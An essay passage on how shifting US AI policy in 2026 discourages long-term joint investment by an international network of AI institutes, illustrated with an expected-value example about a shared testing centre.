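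American AI policy in 2026 left partners unsure what to expect. According to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead while its own AI team was divided over strategy. A Canadian official planning joint work with Washington would have heard in June that the question of new institutions was open, and in September that there should be none. News of a new channel with China came later that month.

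Uncertainty like this affects long-term projects much more than short ones. Suppose the Network's members could build a joint testing centre for 10 that would return 3 a year for as long as the United States took part. If the chance of an American exit is 10% a year, they can expect total returns of 30 and should build it. They break even at 30%, and at 40% they can expect only 7.5 and should not build it. A small exercise that costs 1 and returns 2 within a few months is worth doing in every case, because its returns don't depend on who is in office two years later.

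An institution can survive when its leading state is unreliable, but it may only meet, publish and run short exercises, and never make a large shared investment. This describes the Network fairly well. But it also describes most organisations in their second year, and the Network's members had not planned a joint centre before 2025 either, so uncertainty about US policy may not be the cause.

Milner and Voeten don't offer a test that would settle the question. They set out to encourage research into regime uncertainty, and their evidence is indirect. In a 2019 survey of about 2,000 scholars, for example, 48% expected the dollar to lose ground as a reserve currency by 2025, while 41% expected it to hold steady or gain. Such disagreement among scholars doesn't show that governments are changing what they do.

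Members can limit the damage by making sure that no single country is indispensable. Britain's role as coordinator helps, as does having different institutes lead different exercises. But the other nine can't replace American access to most of the leading AI companies. An American official could promise continued access, but the next administration could drop that promise as quickly as this one revoked the 2023 order.
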